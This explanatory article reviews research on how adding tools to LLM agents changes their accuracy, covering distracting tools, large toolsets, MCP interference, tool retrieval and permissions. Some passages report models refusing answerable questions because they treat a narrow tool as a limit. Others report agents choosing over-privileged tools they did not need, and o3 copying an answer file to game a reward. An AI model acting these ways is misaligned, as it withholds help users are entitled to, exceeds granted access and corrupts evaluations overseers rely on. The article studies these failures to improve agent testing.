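A developer can also add a tool without further training. The model's weights stay the same, so the new tool can't misdirect exploration, inflate value estimates or distort credit assignment. Any drop in performance comes from how the fixed policy responds to the new prompt and tool results.

A tool's description alone can change the model's answers, as it did in the vision experiments. The agent may also choose the wrong tool, which becomes more likely as more tools have similar names. A longer list also takes up more of the context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which the descriptions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. New tools can also lead the agent into situations it handles badly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, describe shopping agents that added items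 to a cart and paid without checking what was already in it, so they also bought anything left from an earlier session, such as a banana.

### How one unnecessary tool can break correct answers

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested whether access to a tool can worsen a model's answers to questions that don't require it. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten fields and paired each with a tool from the same field that couldn't answer it. For example, a model had to find the indefinite integral of x² when its only tool calculated definite integrals. The prompt didn't tell the models to use the tool or to avoid it. The last column shows accuracy with a short instruction added to the prompt.

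| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Trials that called the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

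Across the six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. With the tool available, 1,056 correct answers became wrong and only 16 wrong answers became correct.

Unnecessary tool calls explain only part of the damage. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 380 correct answers but called the tool in only 39 trials. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available.

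Paturi and colleagues think some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. Two findings support this. Accuracy fell most in fields where the tool's job was closest to the question, as with the two kinds of integral. The models also recovered most of the lost answers when the prompt explained that tools are optional and don't restrict which questions they may answer.

The instruction had mixed effects on questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B's rate of calling the tool on them fell from 94% to 72%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. But Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%.

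An earlier successful call in the same conversation did not reliably fix the problem either. It restored 410 of the lost answers but lost 232 others. The researchers ran each question only once per condition, so some of these changes are due to chance. An assistant with a single narrow tool is also unusual, and a model with a broad mix of tools may be less likely to respond as if it had a narrow job.

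### What it costs to make a call

A model can also lose accuracy by using a relevant tool. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models a calculator for school-level maths problems, most of which contained distracting text. They introduced the tool in stages to find out where the losses came from. They first changed only the prompt format, then let the models make calls that returned nothing useful, and finally made the calculator work.

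| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in text | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Effect of the tool-call format | −0.6 | −12.8 | −4.0 |
| Effect of making calls that return nothing useful | −54.2 | −27.6 | −37.9 |
| Effect of making the calculator work | +21.4 | +24.8 | +27.8 |
| Accuracy with a working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call the losses from the format and the calls a "tool-use tax". The third row probably exaggerates this tax, because a model that relies on a calculator will do badly when the calculator returns nothing useful. The overall loss doesn't depend on that stage, and it was just as clear on problems without distracting text, where GPT-4.1-mini fell from 93.2% to 75.4%. Even when the calculator returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2%, so it often failed to use a correct result.

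The loss was much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.5 points, on questions that required finding facts in several documents. A mistake in one step of a calculation carries over to the next, while a model that misses a document may already know the fact it contains.

### From a few tools to hundreds

The *ComplexMCP* tests use 315 tools, many of them in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, booking flights and trading shares. There are 47 tasks, and an agent passes one only if it makes every required change and no others. Li and colleagues tested four models with toolsets ranging from only the relevant tools to all 315. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse with more than 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance.

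Long tool lists therefore weren't the main obstacle for the stronger models. With every tool available, Gemini 3 Flash passed 55% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 passed 42%, compared with 94% for human volunteers. Many of the failures came from not checking the state of an application first, as with the banana, or from giving up after a temporary error. GPT-5.1 passed only 19% of the tasks, largely because it tended to stop and explain why it had failed instead of trying again. Each task is worth about two percentage points, so the tests could easily miss a small effect from the number of tools.

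*ToolMATH* (2026) found that lengthening the tool list had hardly any effect when the right tools were on it. GPT-4o-mini solved about 90% of two-step problems whether it had 10, 20 or 50 tools. When the list contained only tools meant as distractors, accuracy rose from 73% with 10 tools to 85% with 50, probably because a longer list was more likely to include a tool that would work.

In *Beyond Static Tools*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that giving agents a larger tool library lowered their accuracy more often than it raised it. They tested agents on science problems using libraries of 100, 250 and 500 small Python functions, with three models, four subjects and two ways of searching the library. Going from 100 functions to 500 lowered accuracy in 18 of the 24 combinations and raised it in six. Accuracy fell by about two points on average, but the changes ranged from a gain of 5.0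 points for GPT-3.5-turbo in maths to a loss of 11.8 for Qwen2.5-7B in materials science.

As the library grows, more functions resemble the right one, such as another version of a thermodynamic formula with different assumptions, and they can push it out of the three best matches the agents saw for each search. Because the agents saw only those three, an overlong prompt can't explain these losses. Agents with 500 functions did better than the same model with none in 23 of the 24 combinations, so a developer who made only that comparison would not notice that a smaller library was often better.

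### When tools interfere with one another

Tools that work well separately can work badly together. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gave this problem its name. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers bundle their tools into an MCP server, which anyone can attach to an agent.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent system that can already reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a web browser and a command line. If a developer adds GitHub's own MCP server, the system has to choose among three routes at every step, and the routes don't share state. If the system switches code branches in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch. Logging in through the server doesn't log in the browser. Each route can do the job alone, but a system that mixes them can lose track of what it has already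 done.

Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference* that such conflicts are hard to prevent when a user attaches somebody else's server to an agent. Nobody has tested that combination, and the server has no information about which model is using it. A company that builds an agent together with its tools can test the combination and adjust either part.

Microsoft examined 1,470 servers to see how common the conditions for interference are. Most offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256. OpenAI recommended fewer than 20 at a time. About 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". The median result was 98 tokens long, but one tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than fit in GPT-5's context.

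Failures were often hard to recognise. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without an error flag reported an error. One search tool's entire message was "error: job". Many services require a login that the automated tests lacked, so errors may be less common in ordinary use. The survey shows that the conditions for interference exist, but not how much harm they do, because it didn't measure how well agents performed with these servers.

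### Showing the agent fewer tools

Tool retrieval is the usual way to keep a large collection without listing all of it. A search program compares the request with every tool's description and shows the agent only the best matches. In another version, the agent uses a search tool to find what it needs as it works.

Retrieval can greatly reduce the amount of text an agent has to process. The tool descriptions in *ComplexMCP* take up about 30,000 tokens, and the agent processes them again at every step, for a total of about 360,000 tokens in a typical task. But Li and colleagues found that both forms of retrieval lowered the success rate.

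| Tools the agent saw | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 best matches | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 60 best matches | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Results of its own searches | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| All 315 | 55.3% | 41.8% |

The likely reason is that tasks need tools the request doesn't mention. An agent may have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and lift a block on the contact before it can send a message. The descriptions of those tools don't resemble a request to send a message, so the search misses them, and the agent can't ask for a tool it doesn't know about. The researchers used a small, general-purpose program to compare descriptions, so a better program might close some of the gap.

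Retrieval also fails when the request and the tool's description use different words. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) mentions a collection where the right tool for questions about time dilation was called "reflect_notes". On that collection, a keyword search ranked the right tool first 33% of the time, compared with 60% for a search based on meaning.

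A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but so is a longer list chosen at random. Repantis and colleagues correct for this with a measure from *The 99% Success Paradox*:

bits over random = log₂(observed success rate / success rate by chance)

Here success means that the list includes the right tool. If one of N tools is right and the list includes K of them, the success rate by chance is K/N. In a collection of 370 tools, a list of 20 included the right one 87.5% of the time, compared with 5.4% by chance, which gives 4.0 bits. A list of 50 included it 90.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% by chance, which gives 2.7 bits. The 30 extra tools raised the success rate by only 3.3 percentage points.

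The measure shows how selective a list is, not whether the agent completes its task. A list of all the tools always scores zero, yet showing the agent all of them worked best in *ComplexMCP*.

Repantis and colleagues used the measure as a reward to train a small program that decides how many tools to show for each request. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 pick exactly one tool from the list for 120 requests.

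| List | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it was on the list | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose more accurately from shorter lists, but always showing five tools led to about two more correct choices in 120 requests. The difference in accuracy was largest on the 23 requests where the search had ranked the right tool second to fifth. When the right tool was listed, Claude chose it 77% of the time from the variable lists and 61% of the time from the lists of five. But the variable lists included the right tool for only 62% of those requests, so their overall success rate was about 48%, compared with 61% for the lists of five.

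Some of Claude's mistakes may also have been harmless, because the collection contained near-duplicates, such as two functions for the area of a triangle, and only one of them counted as right.

On a larger collection, when the search ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the variable-length lists included it 17% of the time, while a list of the top five never did.

Letting agents search for their own tools has worked better in other tests, even with one of the same models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that in internal tests with large collections of tools, a search tool raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. With more than 50 tools, it also shortened the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

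According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers attached and found that tool search used 47% fewer tokens than listing every tool, with the same accuracy. GPT-5.4 sees a short list of what is available before it looks up the full descriptions. This may help with the problem in *ComplexMCP*, where agents couldn't search for tools they didn't know existed.

### Tools that can do more than the task needs

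An affordance is something a deployed agent can do in its surroundings, given its tools and permissions. Some affordances matter even if the agent completes every task. An agent can answer a question about tomorrow's meetings with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that can also open the user's email and files. Either tool lets it answer correctly, but a mistake with the second can do far more damage.

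In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents use more powerful tools than they need. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offered three tools with limited permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Calls to the limited tools could fail for temporary reasons such as a connection error. The agent had up to five turns. The table shows how often it used a broader tool while it still had a limited one to try.

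| Model | Used a broader tool unnecessarily |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |

Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only 5 scenarios (0.9%). It switched to one in another 13 after trying one limited tool (at least 2.4% of the runs that had not yet switched), and in 35 after trying two (at least 6.7%). The failures were connection errors, which had nothing to do with permissions, and there was still a limited tool left to try after two of them, though trying something else at that point makes sense if all that matters is finishing the task.

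Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce the unnecessary use of broader tools. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the narrowest tool for a legitimate one. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests lowered its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broader tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

An instruction to prefer limited tools reduced the problem, but it worked less well once those tools had started to fail. Training on similar scenarios reduced it more, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change on tests of general ability.

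Average task success can't show this drawback, because every tool in these scenarios completes the task. Suppose two agents each answer 95% of 1,000 calendar questions correctly, but one opens the user's whole workspace for 20 questions and the other for 400. If an error or an attack affects 1% of questions at random, the first agent exposes the workspace 0.2 times on average and the second four times.

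Stricter scoring catches some of this. *ComplexMCP* fails an agent that changes anything it shouldn't, but comparing the state before and after a task can't show whether the agent read private files.

### What to test before adding a tool

A developer should run the same tasks with and without the new tool and count both the tasks that fail only with the tool and those that succeed only with it, as in the four-part account of gain and harm in the vision experiments. The tasks should include ordinary requests that don't need the tool, because Paturi and colleagues found the damage there. Running the tool-free version twice helps show how many answers change without the tool. If 10 of 500 answers go from right to wrong between two tool-free runs, and 40 do so when the tool is available, the tool is probably responsible for about 30 of them.

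If the agent already has many tools, the developer can take some away instead. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) did this with agents that diagnose software faults. It ran the same 25 tasks with all the tools, with log search as the only one of the three external services, and with no external services. Removing tools in groups also reveals overlaps. If two search tools can replace each other, removing either one alone will make no difference, but removing both might.

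The tests should use every tool the agent will have in practice, including those with similar names or purposes. The losses that Lu and colleagues found came from similar functions crowding out the right one, so a test with a few obviously unrelated tools would probably miss them. If the agent uses retrieval, the developer should record separately whether the retrieved list included the right tool and whether the agent chose it. A longer list may include the right tool more often but make the agent worse at choosing it.

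Testing should include some tool failures, with both vague and clear error messages. A test in which every tool worked would have revealed only 5 of the 53 scenarios in which GPT-5.2 used a broader tool than it needed, and would have missed GPT-5.1's tendency to give up.

Permissions should be as narrow as the task allows, and the surrounding software should enforce them, because agents follow prompt instructions less reliably when tools fail. If a task occasionally needs a broader tool, the software can ask a person to approve each use. Narrow permissions also remove some opportunities for reward gaming, such as copying an answer file, which o3 did in Thaman's tests. If the limited tools can't do the job, however, narrow permissions will hurt performance, so the developer should check that the agent still succeeds as often without cheating.

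Retraining makes sense only if simpler remedies fail. A few sentences in the prompt recovered most of the answers that Paturi and colleagues' models had lost, and clearer tool descriptions or a shorter list of tools are also easy to try. If the model still misuses an important tool, training can help. The *ASTRA* agents got better at recognising when no tool fitted after training with irrelevant ones. But retraining brings back the problems of exploration and credit assignment, so the developer would have to repeat the tests with and without the tool afterwards. Retraining also doesn't replace narrow permissions, since the retrained Qwen3-8B still used a broader tool than necessary in more than a quarter of scenarios.

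### Whether stronger models will make this unnecessary

Choosing tools carefully takes work, and better models may not need it. Microsoft expects each new generation of models to cope better with large tool collections. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 in *ComplexMCP* support this, as does GPT-5.4's equal accuracy with and without tool search. If a model can ignore irrelevant tools, a developer who trims the collection only risks removing a useful one.

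By Anthropic's figures, tool search had a similar relative benefit for both models, removing 49% of Claude Opus 4's errors and 42% of Claude Opus 4.5's. It added 25 points for the older model and only 8.6 for the newer one, mostly because the newer model had fewer errors to correct.

General ability also doesn't reliably predict which models handle extra tools well. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers when given an unnecessary tool, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better, but a developer can't assume so without testing.

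To show that a model no longer needs a selected list of tools, researchers could give it the same tasks with only the necessary tools, then with hundreds of others added, including near-duplicates and tools that fail. Its success rate should stay the same, and the tasks it solved the first time should fail no more often than they would in a repeat run with the same tools. The result would have to hold for several kinds of task, with enough tasks to detect a drop of one or two percentage points. Even then, the developer would have a reason to limit permissions, because a model that always chooses the right tool can still make a mistake while using it.
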